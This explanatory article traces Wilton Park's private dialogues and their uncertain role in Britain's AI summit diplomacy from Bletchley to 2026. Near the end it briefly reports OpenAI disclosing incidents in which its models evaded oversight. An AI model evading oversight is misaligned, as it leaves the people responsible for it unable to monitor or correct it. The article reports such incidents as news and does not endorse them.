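# Wilton Park and Britain's AI summit diplomacy, 2023 to 2026

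## What Wilton Park is and how its private dialogues work

Wilton Park is an executive agency of the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO, or Foreign Office) that organises private conferences, called dialogues, on international policy. It has been based since 1951 at Wiston House, a sixteenth-century manor in West Sussex, but now holds about three in ten dialogues elsewhere. It takes its name from an estate in Buckinghamshire and is separate from Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre where Britain hosted a summit on AI safety in November 2023.

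The Bletchley summit dealt with frontier AI, the British government's term in 2023 for general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led public engagement beforehand. On 1 November governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks and cooperation. Bletchley and the later meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi make up the AI summit series. Britain's AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

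Heinz Koeppler, a German-born historian who worked for the Foreign Office during the Second World War, founded Wilton Park in January 1946 to teach German prisoners of war about democracy. More than 4,000 Germans had taken its courses by June 1948. Civilians then replaced the prisoners. When officials in London looked for savings in the 1950s, the Swiss government helped keep Wilton Park open by proposing that it serve all of Western Europe, a remit that has since become global.

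Wilton Park became an executive agency in 1991. The UK government's *Tailored Review of Wilton Park* defines such an agency as administratively distinct from its parent department but legally part of it. The review describes Wilton Park as an "independent convener of neutral and discreet dialogue" on Britain's foreign policy priorities, but it has no legal personality of its own under the FCDO's *Wilton Park Executive Agency framework document 2025* (2025). The Foreign Secretary appoints its chair and approves its strategy and annual plan.

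The Foreign Office is also Wilton Park's main source of money. Based on figures in Wilton Park's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026), Foreign Office funds of all kinds made up about 57 per cent of its income in 2023/24, the financial year of the Bletchley summit, and about 62 per cent of £9.0 million in 2025/26. The rest comes from other British departments, foreign governments, foundations, charities and companies. Wilton Park ran 69 dialogues in 2023/24, 70 the next year and 65 in 2025/26, slightly fewer than the usual description of more than 70 a year. The lease on Wiston House expires in March 2027, and in mid-2026 Wilton Park and the Foreign Office were still considering where the agency should go.

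### From proposal to report

Either Wilton Park or its partners can initiate a dialogue. Wilton Park's senior managers consult Foreign Office directorates, embassies and other departments, and propose events that fit British foreign policy closely, as the FCDO framework requires. Since 2025/26 Foreign Office teams have also been able to apply to a central Priorities Fund, which supported 27 dialogues in its first year. Outside organisations commission events too. Some of these partners pay, but those Wilton Park lists as intellectual partners contribute no money.

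Under Wilton Park's *Event Funding Agreement* (2024) with the environment department, Defra, the department pays a fifth of the money on signing to reserve the venue, dates and staff, and covers any budget overrun. Wilton Park owns the rights to whatever it produces for the event, including the report, whether it produces the work alone or jointly with the department.

Wilton Park's policy staff design the programme with the partners, and British embassies help find speakers and participants. The average dialogue in 2025/26 had 50 people. A quarter of all participants that year came from foreign ministries, 16 per cent from universities and research institutes, and 10 per cent from business.

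Wilton Park's *Event format*, its guidelines for speakers and participants, describes how its sessions run. Discussion is in English, around a table for about 40 people, with more seats at the edge of the room. A session usually lasts ninety minutes, including about an hour of general discussion. The chair opens with remarks of no more than five minutes. Speakers should be brief and provocative, and should not restate official policy. Nobody records the sessions. The programme also leaves time for informal talk.

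Everyone takes part in a personal capacity, not as the representative of a government or employer. Under Wilton Park's non-attribution rule, participants may use what they hear but may not identify who said it. The rule protects institutional affiliations as well as names, so writing "an official from DSIT argued" would break it. If a speaker chooses to go on the record, the chair makes this clear at the start of the session. Journalists may ask individuals for interviews.

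These rules protect participants' privacy from the public more than from the British state. Under the guidelines, lists of participants will not circulate beyond those who attend. But under the framework document, Wilton Park's managers tell the Foreign Office who came and what resulted, and the department has a right of access to all the agency's records. The 2024 funding agreement also allows Wilton Park, the funder and the Foreign Office to share attendees' names, employers and nationalities.

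The public may never learn that a dialogue took place. Wilton Park leaves closed events off its published schedule, which lists 59 of the 65 events for 2025/26. Freedom of information law applies to Wilton Park, but its own staff make the first decision about what is exempt.

### What a rapporteur's report can prove

After the event, all participants receive a report written by a rapporteur. It summarises the main conclusions and recommendations without attributing views to anyone. The guidelines do not specify who appoints the rapporteur, and they include no step at which participants or their governments approve the text.

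Wilton Park's published reports carry a standard notice, as in Dunn (2026), a summary of a dialogue on AI and children. According to the notice, the reports "reflect rapporteurs' personal interpretations of the proceedings". They are not Wilton Park's institutional policy, and they do not necessarily represent the rapporteur's own views. Any recommendations are for participants and do not state the policy of the Foreign Office, the British government or any other participating government.

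A report of this kind is decent evidence that a subject came up and that somebody in the room held a view, as one listener understood it, but it is poor evidence that participants agreed. When Dunn writes that participants suggested a youth AI safety institute, the whole room may have wanted one, or two people may have raised it late in a session. The reader cannot tell how many people supported an idea, or whether an opinion came from an official or a campaigner. Even if the report named the speakers, nobody could hold a government to an official's remark, because the official was speaking in a personal capacity. The Bletchley Declaration has a different standing because governments themselves agreed its text.

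Similar wording is also weak evidence that a Wilton Park dialogue influenced a summit text. If the text repeats a phrase from an earlier Wilton Park report, its drafters may have taken the phrase from the dialogue, or both documents may draw on the same Foreign Office brief. A researcher would need successive drafts of the summit text, or an account from someone who negotiated them, to tell which happened.

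### How a private meeting could affect a summit

Wilton Park describes its role as helping to shape new ideas, building consensus on emerging policies, and bringing the parties to an agreement together to work out how to implement it. Consensus-building is probably the most useful of these for a summit, because officials can try out wording before their governments commit to it. Wilton Park did something close to this in March 2023, when states spent three days discussing the UN's draft articles on crimes against humanity with survivors, lawyers and civil society groups, according to its report *Conflict Related Sexual Violence and Crimes Against Humanity* (2023).

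Rival governments can also learn what the other side could never accept, with less risk than in a formal negotiation, where a concession is hard to take back. Scientists who are not taking part in the summit can spend two evenings with an official attending it.

Participants have given some evidence that these things happen. One told Wilton Park that recommendations from its summary of a February 2025 interfaith dialogue reappeared in the communiqué of a parliamentary conference in Rome that June. Wilton Park also ran a closed session at the Rome conference, so the recommendations could have reached the communiqué that way instead. In surveys covering 51 of the 65 dialogues in 2025/26, 89 per cent of respondents agreed that the event had fostered frank exchange, and 41 per cent that it had helped to inform a change in policy or programmes. The second figure is respectable, but it is the participants'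 own estimate and doesn't show how large the changes were or whether they would have happened anyway.

For AI in particular, the obvious source is *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. It is dated 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened, so it cannot draw on the experience of the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris summits. The *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists the paper under April 2025, and a reader who trusts that date would assume that it does.

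The paper is mainly about track II diplomacy, which means unofficial talks between people from adversarial countries or groups, who may have links to their governments but speak for themselves. The talks it considers would bring together technical experts from at least American and Chinese institutions to discuss catastrophic risks from advanced AI that does not do what its makers intend. Wilton Park's mixture of officials and outsiders, all speaking personally, is closer to what diplomats call track 1.5. Guest and colleagues leave that format to future research and remark that the literature on it seems thinner, so their findings apply to Wilton Park only by analogy.

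Their evidence has three parts. They looked for past meetings that resembled an AI safety dialogue, without a systematic search, and chose three cases:

- The Pugwash Conferences, from 1957, brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to discuss nuclear arms. Historians credit them with a part in the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.
- The Asilomar conference of 1975 produced safety guidelines for recombinant DNA research, and the US National Institutes of Health adopted its recommendations.
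- A series of workshops on AI ethics and governance has brought Eastern and Western participants together since 2019, without a focus on catastrophic risk.

They also draw on their own knowledge of AI governance and on two handbooks by practitioners of track II diplomacy, whose experience is mostly with violent conflict. They say they have little experience of safety dialogues themselves.

Pugwash is the strongest of the three cases because it involved real adversaries and a dangerous technology, and treaties followed. Asilomar had a treaty-like result but did not involve adversaries. By the paper's count, only 12 of its 139 participants came from institutions in countries that were not American allies. The paper does not compare successful dialogues with failed ones, so it cannot show how often such meetings work. Three cases can show little more than that the idea is plausible.

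The paper gives a good example of how rivals learn each other's limits. The diplomacy scholar Peter Jones once ran a track II process in which each side thought its own politics messy and the other side's orderly, and so expected the other to move first. Jones pointed out that they could not both be right, and the deadlock broke. The same confusion could arise between Washington and Beijing over AI.

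A dialogue of the type the paper recommends took place the same month at Ditchley, another English country house, unconnected to Wilton Park. The dialogue was meant partly to inform intergovernmental processes, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), an announcement from the research organisation FAR.AI. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, one of the conveners, later said that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the series' statements in making policy. This remark, in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), supports the idea that experts can reach policymakers through such dialogues, but Zhang is a founder of the series and identified no particular policy. Heide, one of the paper's three authors, also had a stake in such dialogues. Heide helped to develop the Ditchley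 dialogue, the first in the series, and went on to co-found the organisation that hosts the series, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) reports a rise in track II dialogues since 2023.

Guest and colleagues take seriously the risk that a dialogue could do harm. Arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe implies that it will be very powerful, which may make some listeners want to build it faster. Participants who meet their country's rivals may lose influence at home, or officials may suspect them of conducting foreign policy without permission. Technical knowledge could also leak, but Guest and colleagues think this risk is small because researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it, and those who want to keep it secret will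 be on their guard.

Wilton Park already does much of what they recommend. They advise organisers to run the meeting as a joint inquiry rather than a negotiation, leave room for social contact, and move a stuck question to a smaller working group. They also favour not attributing remarks to speakers. They are less sure about hiding participants' names, which makes it easier to attend but makes the meeting less credible, and they suggest publishing a summary if participants are willing.

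Wilton Park fits the paper's advice on neutrality less well. The paper recommends non-partisan money, neutral ground such as Singapore or Switzerland, and help for people who are not fluent in English. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans thought too friendly to communism. A Chinese participant at Wiston House would be the guest of an American ally's foreign ministry, at an English-language meeting that the ministry may well have paid for. The conversation could still be useful, but it would be odd to call the venue neutral.

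The paper also warns against applying its advice to meetings between governments, such as the coming British summit. Governments choose their own delegates and arrive expecting to negotiate. Non-attribution is unusual in such meetings, and the authors suspect that the loss of accountability there could outweigh the gain in candour. Even for unofficial dialogues, they expect much of the influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations afterwards, which outsiders would have little chance of seeing.

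## Before and at Bletchley: Wilton Park and the 2023 preparations

Wilton Park had worked on AI before anyone proposed a summit, mostly on how Britain could develop and use it. It ran an early series of workshops on the government's future AI strategy with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. Senior officials from across Whitehall shared what they had learned and looked for a way to merge existing guidance into a single strategy. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, supported the work along with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body.

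RUSI's undated web page for the project, *UK Government's Future UK AI Strategy*, refers to a plan for responsible AI due later that year, almost certainly the National AI Strategy of September 2021. RUSI says the workshops are "likely to have played a part" in the plan's timing and content. This is plausible, since some of the officials who attended presumably worked on the plan, but RUSI was judging its own project and offers no evidence.

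Wilton Park's next known AI event was a dialogue with India in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The event page, *UK & India towards a digital future*, gives no date either, and the "2024" in its reference number, WP2024, is not a year. The date can be inferred from an April 2022 newsletter by Wilton Park's chief executive, *Delivering on climate promises in a changing geopolitical landscape* (Cargill, 2022), which mentions an AI event "last month" with the same three partners: the British High Commission in Delhi, the Indian technology company Infosys, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science.

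The organisers planned to bring together officials, companies, educators and charities from both countries, with healthcare as the main example. They worried about a shortage of skilled people, made worse by the small number of women in the industry, and about the American and Chinese lead in investment. They also thought work on ethics and governance had fallen behind the technology. Their agenda did not mention catastrophic risk.

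In April Boris Johnson and Narendra Modi announced new cooperation on AI during Johnson's visit to India, and Cargill called this "a great case study" of what Wilton Park can do for policy. It is a weak example, because officials had probably been preparing the announcement for more than a month, and the High Commission, a partner in the dialogue, would have helped prepare the visit too. The dialogue may have been part of the same plan. The High Commissioner's welcome for the announcement, which Cargill also quotes, doesn't mention Wilton Park.

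By the summer of 2023, at least one person at Wilton Park was thinking about international safeguards for AI. Rich Roberts, a programme director, argued in *Artificial intelligence*, an essay for the agency's website, that the time for "tech diplomacy" had come. The essay is undated but mentions Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's proposal for an autumn summit, which he had announced in June.

The essay starts from the call by business leaders and researchers for a pause in AI development. Roberts argues that people who want AI for cyberattacks, disinformation or autonomous weapons might ignore a pause and get ahead, and that states would go on competing. But Roberts thinks governments are worried enough to discuss international safeguards despite their differences over regulation, and should start at once. The essay's main precedent is the Cold War, when slow, careful diplomacy made a dangerous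 technology less dangerous. Roberts thinks Britain could lead because its proposed rules fell between the American and European approaches.

Roberts is more specific about the form of the talks than about their substance. He wants governments, companies, academics and civil society to hold "continuous and serialised" conversations, because the technology changes quickly and trust takes time to build. This comes close to describing what Wilton Park itself offers, although Roberts does not announce a dialogue. The essay names no particular safeguard and does not discuss how one state could check that another was keeping to an agreement. It also expands AGI as "artificial generative" intelligence, with "general" as an alternative. The usual term is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The slip hardly matters in a short essay for general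 readers, but someone closely involved in the summit's technical preparations would probably not have made it.

### Wilton Park's events in 2023

No public record shows that Wilton Park held a dialogue on frontier AI in 2023. The most useful record is Wilton Park's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023/24* (2024), which covers April 2023 to March 2024 and therefore the whole period between Sunak's announcement and the summit. Its schedule lists 53 titles, none about frontier AI. For the weeks around March 2023, just before the period the accounts cover, the website's list of past events includes discussions of nuclear disarmament, critical minerals and climate finance, but not AI.

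Three of the events in the annual report covered AI as part of a broader subject. In October 2023 Wilton Park held a dialogue on economic and technology security in Seoul, where British and South Korean experts discussed cooperation on semiconductors, AI, mobile networks, quantum technology and biotechnology. The dialogue followed up a meeting at Wiston House the year before. South Korea co-hosted the next AI summit seven months later, but Wilton Park's account of the dialogue does not discuss that summit or AI safety.

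The same month, military commanders, researchers and companies from democratic countries spent three days at Wiston House discussing the future of war. They thought that AI might change the balance of power by 2035. Their main conclusion was that NATO needed a "grand strategy" for innovation and for adopting new technologies. They worried that allies would take up AI too slowly, which was quite different from the concerns at Bletchley.

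The third event came closest to the summit's subject, but it began four weeks after the summit ended. Wilton Park, in partnership with the Foreign Office, brought together governments, companies, campaigners, international organisations and academics to discuss technology and human rights from 29 November to 1 December. Wilton Park's event page, *Human Rights and New and Emerging Technology*, lists work under way at the UN, UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the OECD, but does not mention the AI summit.

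*Human Rights and New and Emerging Technology* (2024), a Wilton Park report by two rapporteurs, mentions the summit in one sentence. It credits the summit with raising awareness of the need to steer AI towards promoting human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This is a generous reading of a meeting mainly about the dangers of the most advanced models. Elsewhere the rapporteurs come close to criticising the summit's priorities. They warn that "an excessive focus on catastrophic future risks" could lead governments to overlook immediate threats, such as discrimination and deepfakes in the many elections due in 2024, and they recommend that governments balance the two kinds of risk.

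The rapporteurs favour using existing human rights law over writing new rights, because negotiations could take years and might weaken commitments states have already made. They suggest a specialist advisory service under the UN human rights office, and they want technology companies to be more open about the design and effects of their products. They also want companies to try red-teaming with human rights specialists, where testers deliberately look for ways to make a system cause harm.

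In 2024 the UK government cited one of this dialogue's recommendations in a statement to the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva. The Foreign Office had supported the dialogue itself, so the citation is only modest evidence that it influenced anyone else. It shows that the department openly used a Wilton Park dialogue when doing so helped its case.

The rest of the annual report makes a substantial role in the summit look unlikely. Wilton Park lists the organisations that commissioned its work that year, including nine British government bodies outside the Foreign Office, such as the Ministry of Defence and the tax authority. Neither DSIT nor any developer of frontier AI is on the list. The performance report never mentions the AI summit, although Wilton Park did report helping with other international meetings through a retreat before the Summit for Democracy in South Korea, a conference before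 the Global Refugee Forum, and a series leading up to a UN meeting on antimicrobial resistance. FCDO Services, another Foreign Office agency, records in *Our Annual Report and Accounts for 2023/24* that its interpreters worked for world leaders at Bletchley.

Wilton Park could still have held a closed meeting on AI, because about 15 of the year's 69 events have no public title. That count excludes a conference on African regional organisations, which is missing from the schedule but appears elsewhere in the report. If DSIT had commissioned a closed meeting on AI, the department would probably be on the list of partners, unless Wilton Park withheld its name too. A closed meeting paid for by the Foreign Office would be harder to detect, because the report does not show which Foreign Office teams paid for which events.

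Two weaker sources are consistent with this picture. At the end of 2023 Wilton Park listed "helping governments understand new technologies" among its work for the year, and the events in Seoul and on human rights would be enough to justify that phrase. The Foreign Affairs Committee held its *Artificial Intelligence and diplomacy* (2023) session a week before the summit, with a former Swiss diplomat, a RUSI analyst and two Oxford professors as the four witnesses. Nobody from Wilton Park gave evidence, though a single hearing of outside experts proves little.

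### The official preparations

Sunak put two personal representatives in charge of preparing the summit: Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired the government's research funding agency ARIA, and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser. Much of the diplomacy therefore ran from the Prime Minister's office, which may help to explain why there is little sign that Wilton Park, a Foreign Office agency, took part.

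In September 2023 the government published five objectives. It wanted the participants to:

- reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action
- agree how countries would go on working together afterwards
- identify the safety measures that individual organisations should take
- find areas for joint research, including how to test what models can do
- show how safe development would allow people to use AI for good around the world.

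The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the summit would bring together "a small number" of countries, academics, civil society representatives and companies that had already thought about the subject. Everyone else would have chances to contribute beforehand. Roberts had wanted a wider range of people in the talks themselves.

DSIT organised those chances to contribute. The programme had 24 events, and ministers attended most of them, according to the UK government's summary, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The department's partners were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the trade association techUK, the Alan Turing Institute, the entrepreneurs' network Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution. It also held round tables with chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks, and took questions online.

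As evidence, the summary has limits somewhat like those of a Wilton Park report. Officials warn that a view in it may have come from many participants or only one, and that they did not test whether participants agreed. Participants broadly accepted the summit's list of frontier risks and wanted to add others, including disinformation, bias and job losses. Some thought open-source models could give Britain an advantage. Others feared that complicated rules would favour the largest companies over new ones.

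The most interesting suggestion was for a single assessment of the world's evidence on AI risk, which Britain would be "well placed to lead". The summit later commissioned something very similar, but the idea probably did not come from DSIT's consultation. The UK government's *PH AI Leaders engage in roundtable with UK Ambassador*, an account of a meeting in the Philippines before the summit, records officials already describing a planned "State of the science" report by international experts. The plan may have been made in London and then repeated at consultation events and by embassies.

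Wilton Park is not among the six partners, so it was not a principal partner in DSIT's public programme. Its absence is much weaker evidence about whether it contributed to the diplomacy. The UK government chose the six "to ensure the widest range of domestic voices were heard", and a Foreign Office agency that specialises in international meetings would have been an odd choice for that purpose. The same summary reports separate and extensive discussions with other countries, frontier AI companies and bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, but does not identify the venues or hosts. Any contribution from Wilton Park would have been part of these discussions.

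Privacy alone would not have kept Wilton Park off the list of official events. The British Academy (2023) held its round table with DSIT in private on 12 October, yet both organisations publicised the partnership. The Academy called the round table one of four official events meant to feed directly into the planning of the summit. If Wilton Park had hosted a confidential conversation between governments, however, the absence of a public record would be expected.

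### Two private meetings in October

Two other country-house meetings, both private and both about AI, did leave a record. They took place in the third week of October, one at Ditchley Park in Oxfordshire and the other at St George's House, a conference centre in the grounds of Windsor Castle. The meetings overlapped by two days, and the two groups had very different ideas of what mattered.

The Ditchley meeting, from 18 to 20 October, was the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened scientists from China, the United States, Britain and elsewhere. They focused on the risk that people could lose control of very advanced AI. Before the summit, they published a joint statement asking AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and governments to require registration of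 models above a certain level of capability.

At Windsor on 19 and 20 October, the participants split into four groups to discuss misinformation, social disruption, dangerous activities, and lawmaking and regulation. The organisers deliberately left out existential risk, meaning the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. They also left out bias, according to the consultation's report, St George's House's *AI* (2024), although the participants recognised that bias affected the subjects they discussed. All four groups talked about how much was still unknown.

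St George's House also published the names and employers of its participants. They included a philosopher, a cybersecurity specialist, management consultants and the strategy chief of Socitm, an association for local government technology staff. These people would have to deal with AI in public services and businesses, so an agenda of more immediate, practical problems made sense. The Ditchley meeting involved fewer interests and a narrower question, which must have made it easier to agree on a text.

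The Ditchley statement is much better evidence than the Windsor report for tracing influence on the summit, because its participants put their names to specific proposals that readers can compare with what governments agreed two weeks later. The Windsor report is more useful for learning what a mixed group of professionals worried about in 2023. But the Ditchley statement appeared too late to have shaped much of a text that governments must have been negotiating for weeks. Its signatories could have influenced officials earlier and by other routes, especially Bengio, since the British government was about to give him a leading role.

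Both meetings also show that participants and hosts can be fairly open about a private discussion. The Ditchley scientists signed a statement, and St George's House released a list of participants. A closed Wilton Park dialogue on the same dates could have been just as important and left no public record.

### What the summit agreed

About 150 people representing governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In an open letter on 30 October, charities and trade unions had criticised the choice of participants, according to *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*, by the lawyers Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown.

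On the summit's first day, participants split into round tables on subjects including the misuse of frontier AI, unexpected jumps in its abilities and the loss of human control. The UK government discussed the main points with each table's chair before publishing them in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). It did so as the summit's host, and the points were not British policy.

The Bletchley Declaration carried more weight because 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to it. They recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through deliberate misuse or by accident. They promised to identify shared risks and develop their own policies in response, cooperating where they could. *After the Summit* (2023) records that they also resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier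 AI safety" and to keep up a global dialogue. The Declaration is not legally binding and does not limit what anyone may build.

The summit's other results were more practical. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that states should help test new models before and after release. China had signed the Declaration but did not join this agreement. South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits.

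## After Bletchley: Seoul, Paris and Wilton Park's later AI dialogues

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, where sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, explaining how it would test its models, what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The commitments were voluntary and the companies set their own thresholds, so a firm could keep its promise with a very lenient framework. Several had not published a framework by the deadline.

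Ten countries and the European Union also agreed in Seoul to connect their AI safety institutes, and the United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. The same week, Britain's AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, held a separate conference in the area for companies and researchers to work on the safety frameworks before the Paris summit.

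Britain also supported Yoshua Bengio's report on the state of the science, which the Bletchley summit had commissioned. An interim version appeared days before the Seoul summit, and the full report shortly before Paris. About 100 experts contributed, DSIT provided operational support, and an advisory panel represented thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, according to *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris. The report covered much more than the Bletchley agenda. It listed loss of control under malfunctions, alongside bias and unreliability, and had a separate category for job losses, market concentration, privacy and the environment.

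France and India chaired the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes a turn to "boosterism" at a meeting that should have continued Bletchley's work on safety.

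If RUSI is right, Britain had a respectable reason not to sign. But the United States also refused, and its vice-president, JD Vance, had told the summit that he was there to talk about opportunity, not safety, so Britain's refusal is poor evidence that it was holding out for a stronger text on frontier risks. Days later Britain removed the word "safety" from its institute's name. The word had already disappeared from the summits' names. Paris was the AI Action Summit, and India called the next one, in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

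### Looking for Wilton Park behind the summits

No public evidence shows that a Wilton Park dialogue contributed to the Seoul, San Francisco or Paris meetings. The evidence against one is stronger for Seoul than for the other two, because Wilton Park's 2023/24 schedule runs until about seven weeks before that summit and lists no title about frontier AI.

The only evidence for San Francisco and Paris is a web search that found no such dialogue. The schedule for 2024/25 would be a much better test, since both meetings fell in that financial year. Neither the search nor the schedule would reveal a closed event.

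Wilton Park tends to publicise this kind of work. In *Trust, Technology and Global Partnerships*, the chief executive's newsletter for May 2026, Cargill reports that the agency was "significantly involved" in feeding ideas into the Global Partnerships Conference, a development meeting that Britain had just hosted. Cargill cites Wilton Park's help in preparing, supporting and following up formal processes as a prime example of its growing importance. So it would probably have mentioned a similar role in an AI summit, unless it had promised not to.

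The San Francisco conference suggests why DSIT may not have needed Wilton Park. By late 2024 the department had its own institute, with technical staff who already worked with the AI companies. Those staff could discuss the details of a safety framework with the people who had written it, which a general conference organiser would find hard to match.

### Children and AI, April 2026

DSIT eventually worked with Wilton Park on a different AI subject, children. From 20 to 22 April 2026 they held a dialogue with the NSPCC, a British child protection charity, supported by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families. Participants came from large technology companies, charities, government and regulators. A group of young advocates also took part, and designed and led the opening session. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, heard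 from young people there.

Dunn's report on the meeting, *Childhood in the age of Artificial Intelligence* (Wilton Park, 2026), describes harms that are already happening. People use AI to make sexual abuse images, and children turn to chatbots for mental health support and may get dangerous advice. Some young women avoid politics because they fear deepfakes. Dunn also reports a 200 per cent rise in AI-related counselling sessions at Childline, the NSPCC's helpline, but gives neither the period nor the starting number, so the rise could be from a very small base.

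The young participants distrusted the institutions that were supposed to protect them. They said schools were not preparing them for the future and technology companies did not consult them. When organisations did ask for their views, the invitation often felt like a token gesture and went to the same few people. The companies were more optimistic than the young participants about AI's potential.

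Participants seem to have split over regulation. Some wanted binding rules quickly and pointed out that the Online Safety Act had taken four years to pass. Others worried about stifling innovation and driving companies abroad. One hopeful argument was that companies had protested about the GDPR, Europe's data protection rules, but then adapted to them.

The suggestions for action run to several dozen. Among the more concrete are:

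- safety tests before young people can use an AI product
- a named person at each technology company who is responsible for children's safety
- wider use of AI classifiers, programs that recognise harmful material and block it
- a network called Youth TechNet, through which government and companies could consult young people from across the country
- a long-term trial of young people's use of AI companions
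- an international summit on child-safe AI.

Some of the suggestions overlap. Dunn lists a research institute on AI and childhood, an institute to set global standards and a youth AI safety institute, which could be three proposals or three versions of one. The lists can also make a disputed view look like a general one. In the main text only "some participants" argue for binding and urgent regulation, but the list of suggestions includes "Implement binding and urgent regulation on AI" without that qualification.

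### Adopting AI with Google, May 2026

A month later Wilton Park held a dialogue with Google and the Foreign Office on how governments in emerging economies could use AI in public services. Cargill counted representatives of 17 countries from Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. They discussed gains in health, education and government efficiency, and the risks that AI could exclude some citizens, make officials less accountable, expose private data or fail in a critical service. Wilton Park planned a study of how to build trust in AI and in governments' use of it.

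In *Harnessing and adopting AI*, the rapporteur, Persons (2026), reports that participants settled on three areas of work: learning from one another, training, and trust. They wanted governments to keep shared records of failures as well as successes, and regulators to work alongside the officials introducing the systems. They wanted proper rules to replace "shadow AI", tools that staff use without their employer's approval. They also wanted projects to have a route to full scale from the start, because too many never get past the pilot stage.

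These are sensible recommendations, but Google had an obvious interest in them because it sells AI and computing services to governments. Besides naming Google as a sponsor, the report credits two collaborators below the rapporteur's name, Tom Bushby of Wilton Park and Juliana Moura Bueno of Google, but does not explain what either of them did. An editor's note states that AI tools helped draft parts of the text and that Persons has full editorial responsibility for the content.

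Any influence Google had could have come from helping to choose the question, which can matter more than changing the text. The dialogue was premised on the view that governments should adopt AI, and it focused on how they could do it well. The conclusion mentions accountability and data protection, but not the cost of depending on a foreign supplier or the difficulty of changing to another one. Both would matter to a finance ministry deciding whether to sign a large contract. Cargill's newsletter describes a similar aim for Wilton Park's wider work with technology companies, which is to ensure that AI and the companies "are recognised as serving" people and communities. Read literally, this aim concerns how AI and the companies are seen rather than whether they are useful, though it may just be loose drafting.

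The report does include some advice that a company trying to sell its products would be unlikely to give. Shared records of failures could embarrass suppliers, and Persons insists on evidence and evaluation throughout. Partners that are not companies have interests too. The NSPCC campaigns for stronger protection of children, and the dialogue it co-sponsored produced many suggestions for achieving this. But Google can make money directly from the decisions its dialogue was meant to encourage. Its report is useful for learning what officials from these countries found difficult, but much less useful for deciding whether they should buy.

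Neither dialogue dealt with Bletchley's main subjects, the misuse of frontier models and the loss of control over them. The dialogue with Google is closer to the last of Britain's five aims for the summit, using AI for good around the world. The one on children took up the kind of present harms that participants in Wilton Park's 2023 human rights dialogue had feared governments would neglect. It overlapped somewhat with Bletchley, since participants discussed AI agents spreading abuse material and wanted tests before release, but their concern was that abusers would use the agents, not whether anyone could keep such systems under control.

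### Dumfries House and the Ditchley principles

AI executives met at a British country house in 2026 to discuss that question, but Wilton Park did not organise the meeting. King Charles hosted it on 17 September at Dumfries House in Scotland, the headquarters of his charity. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs private discussions on international affairs, facilitated it. About 30 executives, policymakers and researchers took part, according to *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026). They included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sarah Friar of OpenAI. Narayan attended for the government.

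The meeting came at a helpful time. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had recently resigned with a warning about AI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had responded with an essay suggesting that the industry might need to slow down. The day before the meeting, according to ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had behaved in unexpected or worrying ways, such as evading oversight.

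A royal official had said beforehand that the King would listen and encourage debate without offering his own views, according to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*. But the King called the pace of AI development intriguing and "deeply concerning", and asked whether people did not need "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". Huang, who opposes a slowdown, replied that each company should hold back a product until it is safe enough. None of the executives made a public commitment.

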